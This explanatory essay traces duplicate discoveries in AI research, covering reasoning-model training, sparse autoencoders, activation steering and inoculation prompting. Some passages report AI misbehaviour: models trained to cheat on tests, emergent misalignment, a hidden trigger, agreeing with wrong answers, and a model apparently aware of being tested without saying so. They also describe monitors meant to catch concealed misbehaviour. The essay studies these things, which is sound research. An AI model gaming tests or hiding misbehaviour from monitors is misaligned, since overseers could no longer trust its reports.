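DeepSeek and Moonshot, the companies behind the two sparse attention papers, both released rivals to o1 on 20 January 2025 and described how they had trained them. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%. Both companies had the model write several answers to each question and compared each answer's reward with the group's average. If one answer in four is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. DeepSeek also divided by the standard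 deviation, which makes these about 1.73 and −0.58. Neither company's final recipe used tree search or a separate model to grade each step, although many researchers had guessed that o1 depended on them.

The two papers came out together, so neither company can have built its model from the other's paper. The companies had also announced earlier reasoning models within days of each other in November 2024, and DeepSeek had published its method of comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before o1. R1 and k1.5 are therefore a good example of a duplicate discovery, with o1 as a common precursor.

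Their independence from o1 is harder to assess. OpenAI has not published how it trained o1, so outsiders can't check whether either company found the same method. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model could have contained text from other AI systems.

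The public demonstration helped other teams even without any copying. Suppose a project costs $10 million and its backers give it a one in ten chance of working. Success has to be worth at least $100 million to justify the expense. If a rival shows that the approach works and the backers raise their estimate to one in two, success only has to be worth $20 million. Other teams also learned from OpenAI's charts to concentrate on reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which saved them from trying many alternatives.

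Money was probably not the main obstacle. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for the base model's final training run. A company that already had a strong model could have afforded to try this before September 2024, but would have had less reason to expect success. R1 and k1.5 show that two teams could work out a recipe within little more than four months of learning that one existed, but they are much weaker evidence of how long either team would have taken without o1.

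## Did two teams independently find sparse dictionary learning for language models?

In autumn 2023, two teams that knew about each other's work reported similar ways to break a language model's activations into parts that people can understand. Both had read a public report that already contained most of the method. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) published *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September, and a team at the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), published *Towards Monosemanticity* nineteen days later. The reasoning models look like a less neat case of multiple discovery, but OpenAI had kept o1's recipe secret.

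### More features than neurons

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its answers. Single neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations, are the obvious place to start, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in an image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

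Superposition is a proposed explanation in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A layer with 512 neurons may use thousands of features, so they can't each have their own neuron. Each can instead have its own direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons. The directions overlap, but this does little harm if only a few features are active at any moment.

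Suppose a layer outputs just two numbers but has to represent three features: Arabic script, DNA sequences and Hebrew text. It can space them evenly around a circle:

- Arabic: (1, 0)
- DNA: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Hebrew: (−0.5, −0.87)

Arabic text of strength 2 then produces the activation (2, 0). To read the features back, a program multiplies the activation by each direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the products. This gives 2 for Arabic and −1 for each of the others. Replacing negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU, leaves only Arabic. If a text contains both Arabic and DNA at strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73), and the same procedure gives 1 for Arabic, 1 for DNA and 0 for the third feature. These are the right features, but at half their strength. With many features active at once, the readings would be useless.

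### How a sparse autoencoder separates them

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns them from a large sample of activations, without any labels. Its encoder turns an activation **x** into a long list of feature strengths **c**, using multiplication, addition and ReLU as in the example. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get **x̂**, an approximation of **x**. Training minimises

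*L* = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α Σᵢ *c*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total feature strength, and α sets how much it counts.

Without the penalty, training would not favour a simple explanation. The activation (2, 0) equals 2 × Arabic, but it also equals 3 × Arabic + 1 × DNA + 1 × Hebrew, because the three directions sum to zero. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but with α = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the version with a single active feature.

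### Two papers in nineteen days

Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, an arrangement called tied weights:

**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**), **x̂** = *M*ᵀ**c**

Each row of *M* is one feature's direction, and *M*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. Bricken and colleagues learned two separate tables and subtracted a fixed vector **b**_d before encoding:

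**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**ₑ), **x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**_d

Cunningham's method is the special case of Anthropic's in which **b**_d is zero, *W*ₑ is *M* and *W*_d is *M*ᵀ.

The extra freedom can make the encoder more accurate. If Arabic and DNA often appear together in the example above, an encoder with untied weights can detect Arabic with (1, 0.58) and DNA with (0, 1.15) while the decoder keeps the original directions. It then recovers the full strengths of 2 and 2, instead of the 1 and 1 from the tied version. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated Anthropic's results before publication, made a similar argument. In the SAE he trained, the encoder and decoder directions for the same feature had a median cosine similarity of only 0.5, where 1 means identical directions.

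Cunningham and colleagues tied the encoder and decoder weights because this halved the memory needed and gave each feature a single direction instead of separate encoder and decoder directions. They found that tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a Transformer reads and adds to, but did somewhat worse on activations inside the MLP layers, the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention. Anthropic worked on MLP activations, so each team's choice suited its own data.

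| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public models with many layers | Two one-layer Transformers, trained for the study |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers per token | One MLP layer of 512 neurons |
| Features in the main tests of interpretability | Twice the number of dimensions | 4,096, eight times the number of neurons |
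| Training sample | About 7 million activations for one of the main experiments | 8 billion activations |
| Main judges of interpretability | A language model | A person and a language model |

Both teams had to show that their features meant something. Cunningham's team used an automated test from OpenAI. GPT-4 reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, such as "legal terms and court case references". A language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so plenty of them were hard to describe. On average, features from the early layers still scored far higher than single neurons, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods. This advantage had almost disappeared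 by the final layer.

The team also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They gave it sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should continue with "Bob". They could push the model towards the other answer by copying feature strengths from a version of the sentence with a different name. To do this, they needed to change fewer SAE features than principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

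Anthropic's main judge, one of the authors, scored features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he couldn't guess what it represented, while the median feature scored 12, above the 8 that the team regarded as quite interpretable. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Forcing a feature to a high value made the model write matching text, a form of activation steering. A typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in a second model trained from a different random start, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

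The two papers share a method and a central finding. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic ran much larger and more thorough experiments, but only on a one-layer model. They cite the other team's work on deeper models as a reason to think their own results would generalise.

### Where the method came from

The idea of describing a signal with a few entries from a large dictionary came partly from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to photographs of natural scenes, and the learned dictionary consisted largely of edge detectors resembling cells in the visual cortex. Other researchers later applied it to word vectors, in one case with a sparse autoencoder. In March 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a Transformer's residual stream, so the idea of looking for sparse features inside a Transformer was public more than two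 years before either 2023 paper.

The reason for doing it changed in 2022. That September, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that tiny networks represent more features than they have neurons when the features are rarely active. It suggested three ways to deal with this problem, including dictionary learning.

Three months later Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the start-up Conjecture posted an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made artificial activations from known features and were slightly surprised to find that a sparse autoencoder could recover those features. It worked even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than the true number of features, which is useful because nobody knows the true number for a real model. Results on a small language model were less clear, but the researchers published anyway,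 explicitly so that others could build on the work in parallel.

Their autoencoder was already almost the one both teams used in 2023, so neither team had to invent the method. It had separate encoder and decoder weights, a single fixed vector added in the encoder, ReLU and the same kind of penalty. Tying the weights gives Cunningham's equation, and subtracting a fixed vector before encoding and adding it back afterwards gives Anthropic's.

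### A duplicate or two follow-ups?

The September paper is plainly a follow-up. Cunningham and colleagues write that they built on Conjecture's report, and Sharkey is an author of both.

It is less clear whether Anthropic found the method independently. It proposed dictionary learning before Conjecture did, and its researchers tried both sparse autoencoders and more traditional methods on toy problems. But Trenton Bricken, later the first author of *Towards Monosemanticity*, had commented on a draft of Conjecture's report and repeated its toy experiment. In *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Anthropic's interpretability team cited the report, thanked its authors for comments and used their measure of success.

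At that point Anthropic's team still relied on classical dictionary learning, which searches for the best feature strengths separately for each activation. The team worried that this might not find the features the model itself used, and wrote that its concerns were reasons to favour Conjecture's kind of autoencoder. It hesitated because autoencoders were more fragile in training, but by October it had chosen them. Bricken and colleagues explain that classical methods might be so powerful that they recover features the model itself could not access. They credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was treating them as one option among several.

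Robert Huben, one of Cunningham's co-authors, wrote that both teams had followed the lead of Conjecture's report, though he did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The May update shows that Anthropic knew about the report well before choosing the method, so the method does not count as a duplicate.

The finding that sparse dictionary learning works on trained language models has a better claim to independent discovery. The September preprint came out nineteen days before Anthropic's paper, which is far too short a time to train dictionaries on 8 billion activations and analyse them, so Anthropic did not build its results from the preprint. But Cunningham's team had been posting interim results for months, and Anthropic cites those too. Four of the preprint's five authors also commented on a draft of Anthropic's paper. Both teams ran their own experiments and got positive results,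 but each knew of the other's work.

The two teams' work is best described as parallel follow-ups with a partly duplicated finding. The duplication is good evidence that the finding was solid, but much weaker evidence that no single team was essential, since both teams depended on *Toy Models* and probably on Sharkey's report.

The conference version of the September paper lists its authors in a different order, so it appears as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). Someone counting papers could therefore mistake it for the work of a third team.

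### Matryoshka SAEs

A more convincing duplicate came in December 2024, when Noa Nabeshima and the team of Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Nanda published proposals for the same improvement within a week of each other. Both called it the Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian nesting dolls.

The improvement addressed feature absorption, a problem David Chanin and colleagues had described that autumn. Suppose an SAE has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should be active when "short" appears. If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, they add 2 to the penalty. But the SAE could instead learn a single direction for "short" that already includes "starts with S". By Pythagoras, that direction needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so the SAE can lower its penalty by switching off "starts with S" on that word. Someone using the feature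 to find words that start with S would then miss "short" and have no obvious way of knowing.

A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, using progressively larger parts of its dictionary:

*L* = Σₘ ‖**x** − **x̂**₁…ₘ‖² + sparsity penalty

Here **x̂**₁…ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first *m* features, and the sum covers several values of *m*. The smallest dictionary has no room for a separate feature for every word, so it works better with a general "starts with S" feature that is active on all words starting with S, including "short". Larger dictionaries can add the details.

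The two proposals share an idea, a purpose and a name, but they appeared a week apart, too little time for one team to develop and test the method from the other's post. A 2022 paper on "Matryoshka representation learning" helps explain the shared name. It had already trained networks so that the first part of a vector was useful by itself. Once that paper and a clear account of absorption were available, the remaining step was to apply a known method to a newly described problem.

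The community was also small. Nabeshima and Bricken had both commented on a draft of Conjecture's 2022 report, and Nanda's replication had appeared with Anthropic's paper. Bussmann, Nabeshima, Nanda and Adam Karvonen then published a joint paper in March 2025. When teams merge after a duplicate discovery, they can hide it almost as well as pre-emption does, because later work, such as *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), cites the joint paper and the two proposals look like one.

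### Doubts about what SAEs are good for

By then researchers were asking whether SAEs were useful. Bricken and colleagues had reported that their features recovered 79% of the loss, meaning that replacing the MLP layer's activations with the SAE's approximation increased the model's loss by only 21% as much as deleting the layer did. They warned readers to treat the 79% figure with caution.

Bushnaq (2024), in a post on the forum LessWrong, explained why such percentages make SAEs look better than they are. He estimated that inserting a leading SAE at one point in a language model typically made it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, and deleting a layer raises it to 4. An SAE that recovers 79% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.42. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a well-balanced model with that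 loss would need only about one eight-hundredth of the original model's computation. Lowering the loss by the last few hundredths takes a great deal of computation, which the percentage doesn't reflect.

The tests of interpretability were also in doubt. In 2023 Anthropic trained an SAE on a model whose weights had been randomly shuffled. The company found many features for single words but few others that made sense, and concluded that the features from the unshuffled model reflected something that model had learned. But *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that, across several model sizes, random and trained Transformers gave features with similar scores on automated tests. This might be because a feature for a single word is easy to describe, so an automated judge scores it highly even though it reveals little about how the model works.

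The best-known negative results compared SAEs with a much simpler tool, the linear probe. To build a probe, researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit a weighted sum of the model's activations that separates them. In February 2025 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Max Tegmark and Nanda tested whether probes would do better with SAE features as their input. They chose difficult conditions where a ready-made list of meaningful features should help, including scarce data, wrong labels and test examples unlike the training ones. Probes using SAE features did best on some of the more than 100 datasets, but adding them to the available methods did not consistently improve results.

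About a month later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a language model, including kinds of request that did not appear in the training data. Ordinary linear probes did very well, and probes built on SAE features did worse. The team said it would make SAE research a lower priority.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda are authors of both studies, so the two don't count as a duplicate discovery, even though their experiments were different and they are sometimes cited as separate evidence against SAEs. Nanda had also replicated *Towards Monosemanticity* and co-written one of the Matryoshka proposals, so he was hardly hoping to see SAEs fail, which makes the results more credible.

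Both studies tested whether SAEs help to detect concepts that researchers can already label. SAEs did worse than probes at this, but researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have already thought of. SAEs may still be useful for finding unexpected concepts, because they learn their whole dictionary without labels.

### SAEs in 2026

Researchers still use SAEs, but the largest teams no longer treat them as the main route to understanding a model. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Engels co-wrote, described the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it could measure progress.

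Anthropic took longer to change course. In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. This keeps the basic design of an SAE but replaces the list of feature strengths with ordinary text. The team used it to inspect Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. Kantamneni, the first author of the February 2025 study, was one of the three lead authors of the new paper. In the June edition of *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic still called SAEs a valuable tool and presented a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

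Lindsey (2026) confirmed a broader shift in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. Tools that translate activations into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, although the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence. DeepMind and Anthropic have moved in the same direction about a year apart, but Anthropic could easily have read DeepMind's explanation, so this isn't a duplicate either.

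The interpretability company Goodfire raised a more basic challenge. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued in October 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in InceptionV1, the image network known for its cat-and-car neuron. When he kept the size and training data the same but made ordinary improvements to the design, the share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to nearly all. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are also easier to describe and predict than most researchers had assumed.

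Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis, and it does not show that SAE features are meaningless. Anthropic's 512-neuron, one-layer model may also have had less room for its features than the networks Goodfire studied. But if he is right, researchers trained many SAEs to untangle networks that were less tangled than they seemed. The agreement between the two 2023 papers could not have revealed this, because both teams had taken the superposition hypothesis from *Toy Models* and neither compared its SAE with a better way of reading neurons.

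## Who found activation steering, and how independently?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector, called a steering vector, to its activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In May and June 2023, two teams published results 24 days apart showing that subtracting one set of activations from another can produce a useful steering vector. Anthropic's researchers steered a model that October with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which the earlier methods didn't require. Whether the two teams made the same discovery, or any new discovery at all, depends on how broadly one describes what they found.

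### Subtracting one prompt from another

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, call their method Activation Addition. It starts from two prompts that differ mainly in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". A program runs the model on each prompt and records the activations just before a chosen layer. GPT-2-XL, the main model in the team's early experiments, has 1,600 numbers per token at that point. With only three, the activations might be:

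- "Love": (3, 1, 2)
- "Hate": (−1, 1, 1)
- Difference: (4, 0, 1)

The second number is the same for both prompts, so it cancels out. It might represent something they have in common, such as being a single English word. The program then multiplies the difference by a coefficient that sets the strength of the effect. A coefficient of 0.5 gives (2, 0, 0.5). If the user's prompt has the activation (−2, 2, 1) at the same layer, the program adds the two vectors and the later layers continue from (0, 2, 1.5). In symbols,

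**h** ← **h** + *c*(**h**₊ − **h**₋)

where **h**₊ and **h**₋ are the activations for the two prompts and *c* is the coefficient. Real prompts have several tokens, so the program pads the shorter one with spaces and adds the differences position by position. With "Love" minus "Hate", GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

The team measured the effect most carefully with a vector for weddings. At the best layer, over 90% of the steered continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Because a continuation could contain these words without making much sense, the team also checked how well the steered model predicted existing text. Its predictions improved on sentences about weddings and were about as good as before on other sentences. Single-word vectors for most other topics made the model discuss them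 only 5 to 20% more often, and the vector for "art" failed. The team also spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French, but did not find one.

### Steering towards true answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted models to give more truthful answers. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into repeating common misconceptions, with examples of true and false answers. For each attention head, they trained a linear probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and they selected the 48 heads whose probes were most accurate. Then they changed each selected head's output **a** while the model wrote:

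**a** ← **a** + 15σ**θ**

Here **θ** is a unit vector pointing from the average activation for false answers to the average for true ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. The team applied this change at every token.

*Inference-Time Intervention* reports that its method raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a public model trained to follow instructions. According to a summary on the paper's forum page, the method did better than fine-tuning on the same small dataset but worse than giving the model a few worked examples in its prompt. A reader there estimated that the automated judge had misclassified perhaps 10 to 20% of the answers, and suspected that much of the gain came from a more cautious style. If so, the model would avoid more of the test's traps, even though it may have learned nothing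 new about which facts are true.

The two teams' formulas are closely related. When *Inference-Time Intervention* has only one true and one false answer, its difference between averages is the difference between two activations, as in Activation Addition. The model multiplies a head's output by a fixed matrix before adding it to the residual stream, so adding a vector to the head's output has the same effect as adding some other vector to the stream. *Inference-Time Intervention* is therefore a kind of activation addition that uses many examples, several layers and every token. Its probes only choose which heads to steer. The team also tried steering along the probes' own directions, which worked less well than the difference between averages.

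### How independent were the two teams?

Turner's team first described its method on 13 May 2023 on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research. Li's team posted its preprint on 6 June. Turner's team later wrote that Li's team had independently developed a similar method. Li's team cited the forum post as previous work in the first version of its preprint, so the team had seen the post before publishing.

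The 24-day gap doesn't settle whether the two teams worked independently. It is a short time for a whole project, but these experiments needed few resources by the field's standards, and Li's team used only a few hundred question-and-answer pairs to find its directions. Turner's statement is some evidence of independence, because the team that published first has little to gain from calling a rival independent. However, he could not have known directly when Li's team had the idea.

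The teams' earlier work is better evidence. By the time of the May post, Turner and his collaborators had already steered a small network that searched mazes for cheese. Subtracting a "cheese vector" made it ignore the cheese. Li had worked on Othello-GPT, a Transformer trained on moves from the board game, and described the new method as a way to intervene on a model using an existing technique for finding truth inside it. Neel Nanda had shown that adding or subtracting directions found by linear probes changed Othello-GPT's choice of moves. Both teams were therefore close to the result before May, and they probably reached it separately.

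The order of the two discoveries depends on what counts as publication. Turner's team did not post a preprint until August 2023, so a chronology based on arXiv would put Li's team first. The dating of Peluchetti's diffusion manuscript also depends on what counts as publication.

### What earlier researchers had done

Subtracting vectors had worked in other kinds of network for a decade. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that in a network trained on words, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". In 2016 Tom White made a "smile vector" for an image generator by subtracting the average vector for faces without a smile from the average for faces with one. Li's team used the same subtraction on answers instead of faces.

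Others had steered language models through their activations. Plug and Play Language Models, by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues, used a separate classifier to nudge the activations towards a topic or sentiment as the model wrote. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, came closer still. For each target sentence, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made a small GPT-2 model write that sentence. The model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly when the vector was added in its middle layers.

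They then found such vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews and subtracted one average from the other. Adding 1.5 times the difference turned "the desserts were very bland" into "the desserts were very tasty", while adding the difference without scaling it up changed nothing. So a year before the forum post, Subramani and colleagues had used the name "steering vector", added vectors to a language model's activations, and subtracted averages to get them. The remaining step was to use the activations the model already computes when it reads a prompt, instead of searching for vectors. This made steering much faster and easier to try, but it was a small addition to what they had done.

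Later methods built on the 2023 work. *Representation Engineering*, posted in October 2023 by Andy Zou and colleagues, developed several ways to find and use such directions. Turner and colleagues say it followed their work, and its co-author Dan Hendrycks had commented on the forum post in May. Contrastive activation addition, from December 2023, averages the difference over many pairs of prompts. Turner co-wrote that paper, so it can't be an independent discovery. The persona vectors of 2025 use a similar subtraction for character traits.

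### Function vectors and task vectors

A clearer case of duplication came that October, when two teams posted papers on in-context learning a day apart. If a prompt gives "hot → cold" and "tall → short", followed by "fast →", the model has to work out that the task is to give opposites before it can answer "slow". Both teams found that the model stores much of its information about the task in one vector, which researchers can move to a different prompt.

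Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to a small number of attention heads. They combined those heads' average outputs into one vector and added it to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, which made the model carry out the task anyway. To some extent, they could also add several vectors together to produce a more complex task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, described the process as two steps. The model first compresses the examples *S* into a vector **θ**(*S*), and then uses that vector to answer the query *x*:

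answer = *f*(*x*; **θ**(*S*))

To test this, they took the activation at one layer after the model had read the examples and substituted it for the activation in a run without examples.

The two papers reached the same finding by different methods. One team adds the combined output of selected heads, and the other replaces a whole activation. One day is far too short for either team to have used the other's preprint, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) calls the studies concurrent. Earlier in 2023, Jack Merullo and colleagues had found that a vector one layer adds when a model turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing" in an unrelated prompt. That result covers only a single step of this kind, so it left more for the October papers to discover than Conjecture's report left for the SAE teams. When other researchers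 tried both techniques on many more models in 2025, how well they worked varied widely between model families.

### The argument over prior work

"Task vector" already had another meaning. In December 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues published *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which used the term for the result of subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task. If training on toxic text raises a weight from 0.5 to 0.7, the difference is 0.2. Subtracting that from the original weight gives 0.3, and doing the same for every weight can make the model less toxic than the original.

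When Turner's team posted its results in May 2023, one reader called them the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Hendrycks first complained that the post cited hardly any related work, but he had misread it because of its formatting. He then objected that it mentioned task arithmetic only in one sentence of a footnote. He asked whether the difference between weights and activations mattered much, and wanted experiments comparing the two methods.

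Turner replied that the methods were very different. He found task arithmetic exciting and called it a "dual" version of activation additions, but task arithmetic requires fine-tuning, whereas his team's method needs only a few runs of the model. He pointed out that he had discussed task arithmetic in his earlier post on mazes, and he expanded the comparison in the new one. A supporter added that the method saved an enormous amount of data and computation. Hendrycks asked whether it performed worse as a result, which nobody in the discussion had measured.

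Another machine learning researcher made a broader criticism, arguing that the work on words, images, weights and activations was all based on one idea, and that the post's language about "a new way of interacting" with language models could mislead readers. The researcher added that averaging was more or less one step of gradient descent, so the lack of optimisation was not a deep difference, and that methods that worked on activations usually worked on weights too. Turner thanked the critic and expected the comments to improve the later paper.

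If a linear classifier starts at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on equal numbers of examples from each class, its weights point along the difference between the two class averages. Li and colleagues found that this direction steered better than the one from a fully trained probe, so further optimisation can make steering worse.

The comparison between weights and activations also has some merit. If a layer computes *W***h** + **b**, where **b** is a vector of adjustable constants, then adding a steering vector *m***v** to the output is the same as replacing **b** with **b** + *m***v**. *Why Steering Works* (2026) therefore treats steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters. The equivalence is exact when the same vector is added at every token, as Li's team did. Turner's team steered only some of the tokens, which no single change to **b** can reproduce. Converting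 in the other direction is harder. *First-Order Steering* (2026) gives a method for turning weight changes into steering vectors and describes this problem as underexplored. Researchers were still publishing new work on the link between the two approaches more than three years after the argument, so it can't have been obvious to everyone in 2023.

The disagreement was partly about how to describe the result. The table starts with the broadest description:

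| Description | Earliest known version | The May and June 2023 results |
|---|---|---|
| Shift a network's internal vectors by a difference between examples | Word vectors, 2013 | Two later applications |
| Control a language model by adding such a difference to its weights or activations | Subramani and colleagues, May 2022 | Two later versions |
| Compute the difference directly from activations on contrasting texts, with no search | Turner and colleagues, May 2023 | A probable duplicate |
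| Do this with a single pair of prompts | Turner and colleagues, May 2023 | A singleton |

Task arithmetic is prior art under the first two descriptions, but Subramani's paper is seven months older and much more similar to Activation Addition. Turner's team had discussed Subramani's paper in the post as the most closely related work. The critics therefore had a stronger case against the claim that this was a new way to interact with models than against the team's narrower claim to have steered a language model by adding vectors found without optimisation.

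Counting duplicate discoveries has the same difficulty, because the count drops from many to very few as the definition of a discovery narrows from a broad idea to an exact procedure. The third description is probably the most useful here, because it covers the step that let steering work with little compute and leaves out details that each team could easily have changed.

### How reliable is steering?

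Later tests have been less encouraging than the first demonstrations. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) applied contrastive activation addition to 36 sets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average, but its effect varied widely between examples and was unreliable for many of the behaviours. Earlier studies he cites found that steering could push some answers the wrong way, and that strong steering made the text worse.

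The best predictor of how well steering worked was whether different pairs of prompts gave similar differences in activations. Suppose one pair gives the difference (4, 0, 1), as in the "Love" and "Hate" example, and another pair for the same property gives (−3, 1, 0). Their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which resembles neither. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of example were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concludes that a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours. Rewriting the prompts did not solve the problem, since the vectors from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but performed about equally well.

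Researchers in 2026 are still trying to predict when steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes early optimism as dampened because results depend on the concept, the wording of the prompt, the dataset and the layer. In *Steering by Influence*, Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) attribute the problem to the averages, which pick up unrelated concepts and can depend mostly on a few tokens. They give more weight to the examples that matter most for the target concept, and report better steering on toxicity and truthfulness with little loss of general ability. White encountered a version of this problem with the smile vector in 2016. Women smiled more often than men in the training photographs, so unless the examples were balanced by gender, adding a smile also made a face look less masculine.

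## Which alignment results since 2025 were reached by more than one team?

In October 2025, two teams jointly announced a way to control what a model learns, which they called inoculation prompting. Each team had been studying it before it knew about the other, and the method is one of the best-documented duplicates in alignment research. In the same year, several groups published overlapping explanations of a training failure called emergent misalignment, and two groups built similar tools for describing activations in words. Many of these researchers shared mentors or read each other's drafts, which makes it harder to judge how independent their results were.

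### Requesting the unwanted behaviour

Suppose a company trains a language model on solutions to programming problems, and every solution cheats by simply returning the answer that passes the problem's only test. A model trained on these examples learns to cheat. With inoculation prompting, the developers leave the solutions unchanged and add an instruction to each problem, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". They drop the instruction after training, and the model cheats less than it would have if it had been trained without the instruction.

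Both teams give roughly the same explanation. Training changes a model most when the model gives the examples a low probability. If it gives a cheating token a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is 4.6. If the instruction raises that probability to 0.9, the loss is only 0.1, so training puts little pressure on the model to become more inclined to cheat in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this idea into a rough formula:

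*T*(after) = *T*(before) + *k* · [*T*(data) − *T*(prompted)]

Here *T*(before) and *T*(after) are how often the model cheats without the instruction, before and after training. *T*(data) is how often the training examples cheat, and *T*(prompted) is how often the original model cheats with the instruction. The constant *k* is the share of the change that remains once the instruction is removed. Suppose *k* is 1, the original model cheats 10% of the time and the examples cheat 90% of the time. Ordinary training raises cheating to 90%. If the instruction already makes the original model cheat 70% of the time, training with it raises cheating to 10 + (90 − 70) = 30%.

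In a small test with traits such as confidence and optimism, *k* was close to 1. The formula also explains why the team failed to teach a model empathy without playfulness by training it on answers that showed both. Asking for playfulness also made the original model more empathetic, so the model had little empathy left to learn from training and learned neither trait.

### Two papers with the same name

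Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mainly with GPT-4.1. They trained it on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model learned to use capitals, though less reliably than without the instruction, and still answered in English afterwards.

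They also tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broader misalignment caused by three datasets. One of them contained no harmful answers, only odd tastes such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
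|---|---|---|
| Main models | GPT-4.1 | Open models, most with 2 to 8 billion weights |
| Place of the instruction | System prompt, which comes before the conversation | User's message |
| Unwanted behaviour | Speaking Spanish, broad misalignment, obeying a hidden trigger | Cheating on tests, relying on a false cue, agreeing with wrong answers, toxicity |
| Behaviour to keep | Capital letters, or the narrow task in the data | Coding, scoring reviews, arithmetic, persuasion |
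| Main test of the explanation | Similar prompts that do not mention the behaviour | Whether prompts that bring out more of the behaviour work better |

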